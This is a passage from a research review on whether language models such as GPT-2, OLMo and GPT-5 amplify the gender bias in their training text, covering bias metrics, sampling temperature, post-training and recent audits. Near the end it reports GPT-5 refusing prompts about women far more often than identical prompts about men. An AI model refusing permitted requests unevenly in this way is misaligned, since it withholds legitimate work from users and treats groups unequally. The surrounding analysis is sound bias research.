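| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Have a model randomly swap references to gender and race | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

Adding gender-swapped copies enlarged the corpus by about 59%, and the repetition alone might have changed the model. But adding the same number of copies of randomly chosen text reduced bias much less, so most of the effect came from the balance between genders. Repeating the experiment from four random starting points gave similar results.

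Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias, as balancing gender did, although only 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Stereotypes can therefore come from what a text says about people as well as from how often it mentions men and women. It is unclear how much of either reduction concerned gender, because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also cover race and religion.

None of these treatments removed all the bias. Trhlik and colleagues warn that their small models are useful for finding promising methods but can't replace tests on large ones. These models learn to fill gaps in text, whereas GPT-2 learns to predict the next word.

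### How far "the bias is in the data" holds

A model's training task can also affect the gender of the pronouns it chooses. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models that fill gaps with models that predict the next word, both trained on the same text. The gap-filling models chose neutral pronouns much more often, while the next-word models leaned slightly more towards male ones. Part of this difference may come from the test, since the researchers had to obtain the pronouns from the two kinds of model in different ways. That problem doesn't affect the comparison among next-word models of different sizes, also trained on the same text, in which larger models chose male pronouns less often.

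There is good evidence that "the bias is in the data" in the sense that a model's associations come from its training text. Changing the text changed the stereotypes, in both directions and in several kinds of model. There is less support for the claim that the text alone determines how strong each stereotype becomes, because the type and size of the model also matter.

For GPT-2, the evidence for even the weaker claim comes from other models. None of the retraining experiments used GPT-2 or WebText, and none sampled continuations of "The woman worked as". The released WebText documents are also too few to show which jobs usually follow those words. They contain only about 1,700 sentences that combine "she" with any mostly female job on the list, so the exact words "The woman worked as a" may appear in them just a few times, if at all. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the other 97% of WebText.

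## Does the model add bias beyond its training text?

At temperature 1, GPT-2 probably adds little gender bias beyond that in its training text, though direct tests with paired prompts are missing. In the closest comparison, GPT-2's text linked jobs with gender about as strongly as its training text did. A later study of OLMo, a model whose training text is published, found fewer women in the model's text than in its training text, but the researchers counted women differently in each.

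### The claim began with photographs

The idea that models amplify bias became well known through research on labelling images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that identify the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% in the predictions for new photographs, so the gap between women and men doubled from about 34 percentage points to 68.

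Their bias score is a simple share, where c is a count:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

If the training score is above one half and the prediction score is even higher, the program has amplified the bias. For cooking, the amplification is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The method assumes that the new photographs contain the same mix of people and activities as the training photographs.

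Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 0.05, and only 45.75% of the activities showed any. The average was 0.072 for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people. Zhao and colleagues also tested a program that recognised 66 kinds of object along with the gender of the person in the picture, and found an average amplification of 0.036.

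Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the predictions about objects. Men appeared in 71.2% of the photographs, but the program predicted a man in 75.6%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the program's cut-off so that it predicted men at the correct overall rate, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Almost all of the amplification had come from predicting men too often overall, which is little evidence of bias tied to particular objects.

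They found two other problems with the original score. It treats ovens as male because men appeared in 56% of the photographs with ovens. But men appeared in 71% of all the photographs, so ovens were actually linked with women. The score also doesn't separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. This increase came from the program guessing "man" too often when there was a keyboard in the picture, even though it predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men.

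Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure amplification separately in each direction:

gender to task = P(predicted task | gender) − P(task | gender)

task to gender = P(predicted gender | task) − P(gender | task)

They first check whether a task and a gender occur together more often than chance would predict. If the pair occurs less often, they reverse the sign so that a positive number always means a stronger association. They then average over all the pairs.

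For text, the task is a job. "The woman worked as" tests the direction from gender to job, and "The nurse said that" tests the direction from job to gender. In the first direction, amplification for "nurse" would be

P(nurse | "The woman worked as a") in the model − P(nurse | "The woman worked as a") in the training text

A prompt like "The woman worked as a" has no single right answer, unlike the question of whether a photograph contains an oven, so someone has to choose the reference. To show how much this choice matters, Wang and Russakovsky scored one set of predictions from FitBERT, a tool that uses BERT to fill blanks, against several references.

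| Reference | Job to pronoun | Pronoun to job |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between "he" and "she" | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | −0.0002 ± 0.004 |
| American workforce, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

Only the Wikipedia row measures amplification in the sense used here, because Wikipedia was part of BERT's training text. BERT slightly strengthened the link from job to pronoun but did not detectably change the link from pronoun to job, which is the direction that paired prompts test. However, the two columns are on different scales. Each of the many possible jobs has a small probability, so even the comparison with an even split gives only 0.008 in the second column.

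### Why the sampling method matters

Training gives a language model no reason to exaggerate. The model is penalised according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If p is how often each word follows in the training text and q is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

loss = −Σ p(word) log q(word)

A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in some context the text continues with "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time. A model that gives "nurse" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.673. Overstating the association raises the loss to 0.696 at 70% and 0.984 at 90%. Understating it also raises the loss, to 0.693 at 50%.

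The best strategy is different for a program designed to get as many labels right as possible. If it always answers "nurse", it is right 60% of the time. If it randomly answers "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always choosing the likelier answer is more accurate, but it means the program never answers "doctor". The programs that Zhao and colleagues tested chose the highest-scoring answer, which helps to explain why they amplified bias.

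A language model can behave in either way, depending on how people generate text from it. At temperature t, the share of "nurse" in the example is

0.6^(1/t) / [0.6^(1/t) + 0.4^(1/t)]

| Setting | Nurse | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Always the most likely word | 100% | 0% |

The model is the same in all four rows. Only the first reproduces the training text.

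Lowering the temperature widens the gap between men and women in paired prompts. In the invented example that introduced these prompts, "mechanic" is four times as likely as "nurse" after the prompt about the man, and "nurse" is 14 times as likely as "mechanic" after the prompt about the woman. The odds ratio is therefore 4 × 14 = 56 at temperature 1, and it rises to 56², or 3,136, at temperature 0.5.

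Cutting off unlikely words can also make jobs look more concentrated. Kirk and colleagues found that five jobs made up 41% of GPT-2's output for women, but they sampled from only the 50 most likely words at each step, so part of that concentration could come from the sampling setting. For example, if those 50 words had 80% of the probability (an invented figure), the cut-off would increase each word's probability by a quarter, and five jobs with 33% of the model's probability would make up 41% of its output.

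*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) applies the same idea to models whose output ends up in the training data of later models. Taori and Hashimoto found that bias stays more stable when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In text generation, bias was more stable with sampling than with beam search, which looks for high-probability text.

They also derived a limit on how far bias can drift over many rounds. In a simplified version, each new model adds a drift of δ to whatever bias is in its training data, and people write a share h of that data. The total drift D then settles where

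D = (1 − h) × D + δ, so D = δ / h

If each model adds two percentage points of bias and people write a fifth of the new text, the added bias levels off at ten points. This hardly affects GPT-2, whose training text ends in 2017, but a small amplification could matter more for later models.

The theory applies only if the model fits its training text well, and GPT-2 still underfitted WebText. A good average fit also doesn't guarantee a good fit on any particular prompt. If "The woman worked as a" was rare in WebText, GPT-2 would have to rely on what it learned from similar sentences. Sentences about workers in general would weaken the gender difference, while sentences in which a woman's gender is central to the story could strengthen it.

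### GPT-2's text and its training text

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, made the comparison for GPT-2 medium. They define social bias as the distance between the associations one observes and a set of reference associations:

bias = D(observed, reference)

When the training text is the reference, this distance doesn't show whether the model is more or less biased than the text. If 80% of the text's single-gender passages about nurses mention women, a model at 70% and a model at 90% are equally far from the text, but only the second has amplified the association. Detecting amplification requires measuring the bias of both the text and the model against the same standard, then subtracting the text's bias from the model's.

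Bommasani and Liang compared the associations of eight professions at three stages:

- **The training text.** They used documents that OpenAI had held back from the same collection. For each passage of three sentences that mentioned the profession, a program checked for words such as "she" and "uncle". A passage counted for one gender only if it contained no words for the other.
- **GPT-2's internal representations.** They ran GPT-2 on the corpus and took the numbers that its last layer computed for the profession. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on people's judgements, then predicted from these numbers whether the profession was linked with a man, a woman or neither.
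- **GPT-2's own text.** They applied the first method to 250,000 texts that GPT-2 had written without a prompt.

The summary below is calculated from the researchers' results for the eight professions. They don't state what the sign of a number means, so the summary counts a positive number as more bias, which fits their conclusions.

| Comparison | Average difference | Lowest and highest | Professions with an increase |
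|---|---|---|---|
| Representations minus training text | 0.047 | −0.063 and 0.176 | 5 of 8 |
| Generated text minus representations | −0.057 | −0.166 and 0.089 | 3 of 8 |
| Generated text minus training text | −0.010 | −0.119 and 0.049 | 5 of 8 |

Bommasani and Liang conclude that GPT-2's representations amplify gender bias, but that much of this bias doesn't appear in the text it writes. The generated text was marginally less biased than the training text. They warn that the hidden associations could still emerge if someone trained the model further for another task.

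With only eight professions, neither result is precise. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the average difference, −0.03 to 0.12 for the representations and −0.06 to 0.04 for the generated text, both include zero. The generated text was slightly more biased than the training text for five of the eight professions, but its average difference is negative because of larger decreases in the other three.

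### Did the probe create the amplification?

The result for the representations has a further weakness. Bommasani and Liang measured the training text by counting words automatically, but they trained the probe to imitate human readers, who tend to find stronger associations. In their Wikipedia results, the same eight professions were on average 0.38 away from an even split when people judged the passages and 0.27 away when a program counted words. This difference of about 0.10 is twice the amplification they found in GPT-2's representations.

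Some of the gap for Wikipedia may come from which passages people happened to judge. The probe also shares a problem with the image programs, because it picks the most likely label for each passage. If the representation of "nurse" in an unclear passage suggests a woman with 60% probability, the probe labels the nurse a woman every time. It could therefore show amplification even if GPT-2 had preserved the association exactly.

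The comparison between the training text and the generated text avoids these problems. It applies the same word lists, and the same rule for passages that mention both genders, to three-sentence passages from each. Any error in the method should affect both about equally, so this comparison is the best evidence on whether GPT-2's output is more stereotyped than its training text.

Some doubt remains because Bommasani and Liang don't state which sampling setting produced the 250,000 texts. A cut-off such as top-k could have strengthened the associations. If the texts came from plain sampling, they were probably less coherent than human writing, which could hide a little amplification. For example, a story that starts with a female nurse and drifts to an unrelated man would weaken the measured association.

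Text that GPT-2 generates without a prompt also shows its average behavior across everything it writes about a topic, such as nurses. That average could match WebText even if GPT-2 exaggerated the gender difference after the prompt "The woman worked as a".

### OLMo and its open corpus

Outsiders can study the full training text of some newer models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared OLMo 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, with Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens it was trained on.

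One study sampled 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

They then gave OLMo 23 prompts about each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Thirteen were neutral, five described a capable worker and five an incapable one. They generated 50 continuations of each prompt at each of four sampling settings, which produced about a million texts from the base model. The study's total of over 3 million also includes texts from two post-trained versions of OLMo.

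The stereotype score for an occupation is the distance between its share of women and 50%, so 25% and 75% women both score 0.25. The average score was 0.25 in Dolma, OLMo's training text, and 0.35 in the base model's output. Thaler and colleagues conclude that OLMo amplifies the bias in its training text.

"Amplification" here mainly means that women's share was lower in the output than in the corpus, by 8.5 percentage points on average. If men were in the majority for every occupation, this drop alone would raise the average score by 0.085, most of the reported increase of 0.10. On the researchers' other measure, the same drop has a negative sign, and they call it "de-amplification" for women elsewhere in the paper.

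The table shows approximate shares of women, worked out from the published scores for each sector.

| Sector | Women in Dolma | Women in OLMo's output |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 7% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% |
| Arts and media | 29% | 23% |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 41% | 30% |
| Cleaning | 52% | 54% |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% |

A fall in women's share can reduce stereotyping. In personal care, women's share also fell, which brought the sector closer to an even split and improved its stereotype score from 0.08 to 0.02. Cleaning was the only sector in which women's share rose.

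Paired prompts cannot reveal a general fall in the number of women, because the researcher chooses the gender. Suppose a model reduced the odds of a woman by 40% for every job. Women's share would fall from 50% to 37.5% in one job and from 80% to 71% in another, but the odds ratio between the two jobs would stay the same. The model's output would be more male overall, without linking either job more closely with a gender.

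OLMo's output seems to show more than a general fall in women's share. The share fell more steeply in installation and repair than in the arts, and it rose slightly in cleaning. In log odds, the shares for all 22 sectors are spread about a third more widely in the output than in Dolma, as one would expect if OLMo had strengthened the associations between jobs and gender.

### Different counts for the corpus and the output

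The same pattern could also come from a difference in how Thaler and colleagues counted. They counted gender words sentence by sentence in Dolma, but in OLMo's output they classified each whole text and discarded every text that contained both male and female words.

Discarding mixed texts exaggerates the share of whichever gender is more common. Suppose each text mentions two people, and each is a man with 60% probability, independently of the other. Both are men in 36% of the texts and both are women in 16%. Without the mixed texts, the share about men rises to 36 / (36 + 16), or 69%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cause the same shift, but here the model hasn't changed. The real effect must be smaller, because the gender words in a short text often refer to one person. But it is in the right direction, so it could explain at least part of the wider spread.

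Another difference makes the output look more stereotyped than the training text. OLMo's prompts make the worker the subject, so a "he" that follows usually refers to the worker. In Dolma, as in the pronoun counts for WebText, "he" may refer to someone else.

These problems may not explain the whole result. Women's share also fell in personal care, where women were the majority and discarding mixed texts should have raised their share. OLMo may therefore have a real tendency to write about men. A fair test would divide Dolma and the output into passages of the same length and apply the same rule to both, as Bommasani and Liang did for GPT-2.

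Thaler and colleagues also tested whether sampling settings affected the share of women. They compared plain sampling at temperature 1 against top-k sampling at 40, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. The differences were statistically significant, but the sampling setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation. They concluded that their practical effect was minimal.

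The sampling setting can have a meaningful effect even if it explains a low percentage of the variation, because occupations differ so much from one another. Suppose the share of women varies between occupations and prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and temperature 0.7 lowers it by six points. The sampling setting would then explain under 2% of the variation, even though six points is most of the average fall that the study reports. The average for each setting would be more informative. Still, sampling alone probably didn't cause the difference between OLMo and Dolma, because the base model's results were similar across all four settings, including plain sampling at temperature 1.

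Like Bommasani and Liang, Thaler and colleagues measured which gender goes with a given job, whereas paired prompts test which job goes with a given gender. A model could write about too many male nurses and still give women nursing jobs exactly as often as its corpus does, so neither study establishes whether the model adds bias when it continues "The woman worked as".

### Speech translation and medical notes

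Other recent comparisons with training data give mixed results. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a system must choose between the masculine "diventato" and the feminine "diventata". The systems had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count the masculine and feminine forms of each word in it.

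They then replaced the system's information about the audio with zeros, which left only its expectations about the language.

| System | Masculine forms in the training data | Probability of the masculine form without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 68–71% | 74–81% |
| Conformers | 68–72% | 63–64% |

The Transformer strengthened the general preference for masculine forms, while the Conformers, which use a different design to process the audio, weakened it. Conti and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so sampling can't explain either result. But a system never receives empty audio during training, so the probabilities it assigns when given empty audio may not be reliable.

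With the audio restored, the speaker's voice often outweighed how common each form of a word was in the training data. In 173 of the 197 cases where the Transformer chose a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one. The researchers conclude that the systems learned a broad preference for masculine forms more than a separate gender balance for each word. If GPT-2 learned in a similar way, its bias after a particular prompt could differ from the frequencies in WebText even if its overall balance was right.

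Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, makes a much stronger claim for amplification. ClinicalBERT is BERT trained further on American hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into sentences from the notes and measured how the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused" differed from their probability with "White male". Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. Soetan takes this as evidence that most of the bias comes from the model.

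If "refused" is more common in notes about Black patients but the model makes the word less likely for them, the model has reversed an association, which isn't amplification by the usual definition. The paper's detailed tables also list only 17 significant differences, not 32.

The comparison has deeper problems too. It groups word frequencies by the race in each patient's hospital record, which would have been in ClinicalBERT's training text only if the note mentioned it. The model was also trained on BERT's general text before any hospital notes, so an association that contradicts the notes may come from that earlier training. The published frequencies are broken down only by race, so the one listed difference between White women and White men, a lower probability of "refused" for women, has no matching figure for women in the notes. Soetan's results show that a model's predictions can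 differ from simple word counts, but they provide almost no evidence on whether models amplify gender bias.

### What each side can claim

With plain sampling, the evidence favours the view that GPT-2 mostly repeats the bias in its training text. Training penalises exaggeration, and the only comparison that measured GPT-2's corpus and output in the same way found almost no average difference between them. That comparison covered eight professions and used no prompts, so it doesn't show that the match holds for every job or prompt.

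Models do strengthen bias in many practical uses, because low temperatures and always choosing the most likely word both exaggerate whatever the model has learned. OLMo and the speech-translation Transformer also suggest that some models lean more towards men than their training data does. They are weaker evidence that a model links particular jobs with women or men more closely than its training data does.

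Researchers could test this directly with an open corpus such as Dolma. They could collect every sentence that begins "The man worked as a" or "The woman worked as a", extract the jobs, and compare them with the jobs in OLMo's continuations of the same openings at temperature 1. If Dolma contained 1,000 examples of each opening, and "nurse" came next in 7% of the examples about a woman, 1,000 continuations would usually be enough to detect a rise to about 10.5%. Detecting a smaller rise would require more examples, which are limited by how often people have written those exact words.

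## Does further training on instructions and preferences remove the difference?

Post-training seems to remove most of the openly hostile text about women that GPT-2 sometimes wrote, but it doesn't remove the gender difference. Post-trained models still link some jobs and traits with women and others with men. Some also write about women more often than base models do, and in several tests from 2026 they treated men worse. GPT-2 never had post-training, so this evidence comes from later models.

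### What post-training does

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses. Many continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred of two responses to the same request more likely relative to the rejected one. Some add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as maths problems and rewards the correct ones.

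Training on instructions and preferences can change gender associations even if nobody designs it to. The sample responses may mention more female engineers than the web does, or raters may prefer responses that avoid stereotypes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones, so it can make the model more likely to write about women even if the preferred responses mostly mention men, as long as the rejected responses do so even more.

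Post-training can make a model write about women more often without weakening a stereotype. If it triples the odds that a character is a woman for both nurses and carpenters, women appear more often in both jobs, but the link between job and gender stays as strong as it was.

### OLMo 7B: more women, but few in manual trades

Thaler and colleagues found fewer women in the base OLMo 7B's output than in its training corpus, Dolma. They also tested two post-trained versions, one with only SFT and another, called Instruct, with SFT followed by DPO. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of each version's output was above or below their share in Dolma.

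| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |
| **Average, all occupations** | **−9** | **+11** | **+27** |

The increase was smallest in the manual trades, so post-training widened the gap between professional and manual jobs. In Dolma, women's share was about 19% in architecture and engineering and about 13% in construction. In the Instruct version's output, it was about 70% in architecture and engineering and about a quarter in construction.

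The average stereotype score doesn't show this change because it measures only the distance from an even split. It fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.21 after SFT, then rose to 0.25 in the Instruct version, the same as in Dolma. Dolma has that score mainly because men dominate most occupations, while the Instruct version has it partly because women now dominate many of them.

The training data may explain part of the shift. Calculated from the published scores, women's average share was roughly 27% in Dolma, 38% in the SFT version's output and 54% in the Instruct version's. The SFT version's share is close to that in the SFT data, where 39% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were female. The Instruct version's share was higher even though the preferred responses in its DPO data leaned male. The rejected responses leaned male more strongly (an average imbalance of 20.4%,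 compared with 12.8%), so the contrast could have raised women's share.

The base model received unfinished sentences such as "The [occupation] works", while the post-trained versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]", so some of the difference between them may come from the wording rather than the training. The SFT and Instruct versions received the same requests, so the rise of about 17 percentage points between them is better evidence that training had an effect.

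### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They had each version write short stories about workers in 15 jobs, with and without a university education. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left it open.

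In the gender-given setting, the researchers measured how varied the stories were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between stories from the same prompt. In the gender-assumed setting, a separate model classified the worker in each story as male, female or neither. In a test on stories with a stated gender, its labels were correct for 90.5% of them.

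| Stage, compared with the base model | Change in variety, men | Change in variety, women | Odds ratio for a female worker (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.99 | +0.27 | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) |
| DPO | +0.69 | +0.03 | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) |
| RLVR | +0.84 | +0.13 | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) |

Post-training reversed the gap in variety instead of closing it. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. After RLVR, stories about men were more varied by about 0.49. The changes in variety are also in standard deviations, and the last two for women are not statistically significant.

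Sentiment and regard in the stories fell for both genders after post-training, but sentiment fell less for women. By the last stage, stories about women were less varied than those about men but about 0.44 standard deviations more positive, so a test of tone alone would suggest that the model favoured women.

When the prompt left gender open, post-training made a female worker more likely. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% chance of a woman to 76%, or a 10% chance to 26%. The estimate rises at every stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the order of the three stages is uncertain. The difference between each stage and the base model is clearer.

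These odds ratios can't show whether stereotypes about particular jobs became weaker, because the regression behind them assumes that post-training multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job. The shares for individual jobs are more informative, and they show that male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to go to women. Across all versions of the model, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.2 times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist.

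As with OLMo 7B, the base and post-trained versions received different prompts, so the jump from the base model to SFT may partly reflect the wording. The gender-assumed prompts also included an instruction to fill in details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". In Gao and Kreiss's experiments, mentioning gender made "he" less likely, which may help explain why even the base OLMo 3 assumed a woman more often than labour statistics would suggest for nearly all of 84 jobs, while the base OLMo 7B leaned towards men.

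Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male words in the SFT data. They consider this 7.7% female surplus too small to explain the shift, especially since most mentions of jobs in the data were associated with men.

However, their check of jobs may have missed the most relevant text. The program labelled workers' gender only in the user's side of each exchange, while SFT mainly teaches a model to write the response. The word counts also combine every kind of text, so they can't show which gender the responses give to invented characters. If those characters were mostly women, the model could have learned to make characters female more often, even though the data looked nearly balanced overall.

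A similar pattern appeared earlier in ChatGPT. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites research by Spillner in which women were overrepresented in ChatGPT's stories about fields that women dominate and about some fields that men dominate. It also cites Lucy and Bamman's study of GPT-3, whose stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

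### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, compared 450,000 continuations from OpenAI models released between 2019 and 2025. They used five openings about women: "Women can", "Women cannot", "Women should", "Women should not" and "Why are women so". They also used the same openings about men and people. Each of 15 models continued each prompt 2,000 times. GPT-5 counts as two models because the researchers tested it with and without an instruction to act as a sentence-completion model.

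Themes of sexual violence disappeared in GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researchers used software to group texts with similar content into topics, and none of the 15 topics with "rape" or "raped" among their main words came from those two models. The published sizes of these topics add up to about 6% of GPT-2's continuations about women, compared with just under 2% of those about men or people. Some of these texts were about crime or legislation, so they weren't all hostile to women.

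The number of texts in such a topic had already declined between versions of GPT-3, from 325 in the base version to 228 in the version with supervised fine-tuning and 51 in the version that also learned from human preferences. This suggests that post-training contributed to the decline, although OpenAI may have changed other things between these versions.

The other results changed direction more than once. In the table, a positive figure for negative regard means that women fared worse.

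| Generation | More positive sentiment | Texts with negative regard, women minus men | Number of topics, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Men | +6.6 points | 0.91 |
| GPT-3 | Men | +2.3 points | 1.06 |
| GPT-4 | Women | −5.6 points | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | Women | +14.2 points | 0.89 |

Sentiment and regard both switched from favouring men to favouring women at GPT-4. Regard switched back at GPT-5, where texts about women were more positive in sentiment but more often negative in regard. One possible reason is that the regard classifier scores texts as negative when they describe discrimination against women in order to condemn it. The classifier also predates GPT-4, so it may handle this kind of writing poorly.

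In GPT-2, the texts for women covered 91% as many topics as those for men. The figure fell to 58% in GPT-4 and rose to 89% in GPT-5. But a count of topics doesn't reflect how evenly the texts are spread over them. The published entropies (H) do, and if they were calculated with natural logarithms, e^H gives the equivalent number of equally common topics. By this measure, women had 82% as many topics as men in GPT-2, 60% in GPT-4 and 62% in GPT-5, so the narrowing seems to have lasted.

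### Is the harm "laundered"?

Wyer and colleagues call the overall pattern "harm laundering". They argue that training turned explicit harm into subtler discrimination that standard toxicity scores don't detect. As evidence that harm grew, they report that the gap in regard between women and men tended to be larger in models released later, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This calculation ignores the direction of the gap, so a gap that disadvantages men, as in GPT-4, counts toward the increase just as one that disadvantages women does.

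The prompts also limit what the results can show. "Why are women so" tends to lead to a generalisation about women, and "Women should not" to a restriction or an objection to one. The prompts about men are just as loaded, so comparing the two genders is reasonable, but the researchers acknowledge that the rates don't represent ordinary use. A base model continues the sentence, while an assistant may treat it as an unclear or offensive question. Part of the change from GPT-2 to GPT-5 therefore reflects a shift in the kind of text produced, from web prose to replies.

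Refusals make the samples less comparable. Without the added instruction, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men. Wyer and colleagues see this as laundering that begins before the model writes any text. A simpler explanation is that post-training made GPT-5 more cautious about sexist generalisations about women than about men. This is unequal treatment, but not hidden hostility towards women. GPT-5 named gender discrimination as the harm to avoid in 58.4% of its 967 explanations for refusing prompts about women.

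The length limit also varied, from 150 tokens for GPT-2 to 100 for GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the researchers later cut all texts to 100 words. With GPT-5, adding one instruction reduced the gap between women and men in the use of words about equality and empowerment from 20.4 percentage points to nearly zero. Differences between generations may therefore reflect how the researchers queried the models as well as how OpenAI trained them.

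Breast cancer is a striking example of laundering. One GPT-5 topic contained 1,997 texts about men, and its main words included "breast" and "cancer". The phrase "breast cancer" appeared in 701 of the 10,000 continuations about men and in none of those about women. Wyer and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 presents a disease that mainly affects women as a men's issue and erases it from texts about women.

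The software may have formed this topic simply by grouping GPT-5's replies to the prompt "Men can". The topic's main words also include "men", "can" and "get", and its size is almost exactly 2,000, the number of continuations that GPT-5 wrote for that prompt. In the quoted example, GPT-5 lists questions the user might have meant, including whether men can get breast cancer or get pregnant. People have a reason to ask whether men can get breast cancer, because it is rare in men and many don't know that it happens, but few would ask the same about women. The difference could therefore reflect reporting bias, the tendency to write about what is unusual, rather than erasure.

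Human judgments also give the theory little support. The researchers had people check a sample of texts that a sexism detector had flagged but a toxicity detector had not. They judged 76.9% of these texts from GPT-2 demeaning or stereotyped, compared with none from GPT-4 and 8.3% from GPT-5 without the added instruction. They judged none of the 23 breast-cancer texts in the sample harmful. Wyer and colleagues accept that those texts are harmless individually but say the harm lies in their uneven distribution. The sample included only 62 flagged texts, so these percentages are rough.

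The study shows that toxicity scores can miss sexism, most clearly in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that later models still write differently about women and men. It doesn't establish that the old harm turned into a new kind. It reports only a pattern across model generations, since training data, model size and filters changed along with post-training.

### Tests in which men fare worse

In several tests of newer models, men are at a disadvantage. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They repeated each question 50 times. The table shows six of the models' average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

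| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. Three, including Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4-Flash, showed no gender gap because they gave the same answer every time, but DeepSeek's answer was that abuse and torture are acceptable regardless of the victim's gender. Two models sometimes refused to answer, and all 24 refusals concerned female victims.

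Bolzoni and Capraro used only one wording, and that wording could have produced some of these extreme gaps. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) varied the wording and the emergency for six "decision models", which choose between fixed options so that other software can act on the answer. All six gave a higher average rating when the victim was a man, in every combination of act and emergency. The size of the gap varied widely, but its direction is unlikely to depend on one phrase.

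The gaps were much smaller in decisions about loans, visas and medical treatment than in an imagined apocalypse. Five of Havinga's six models gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer, with an average gap of at most 1.5 percentage points. Switching the person in the prompt from a man to a woman changed the final decision in 1% to 3.5% of cases.

*Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in how models respond to misconduct. When a man was at fault, the models used more punitive words and more often placed the full blame on him. When a woman had done the same thing, their language was more therapeutic and more empathetic toward her.

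It is unclear how much post-training contributes to these results, because Bolzoni and Capraro tested no base models. They cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, so the models could have learned the same tendency from human writing. The pattern also fits an old stereotype that women need protection and men can endure harm.

### Friendly text can still be stereotyped

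A model can be polite to both genders and still write to them in stereotyped ways. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests, such as "Write a persuasive message asking my female coworker to swap lunch shifts with me" and the same request with "male" in place of "female". Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the two messages on 19 categories of persuasive style, but did not measure hostility.

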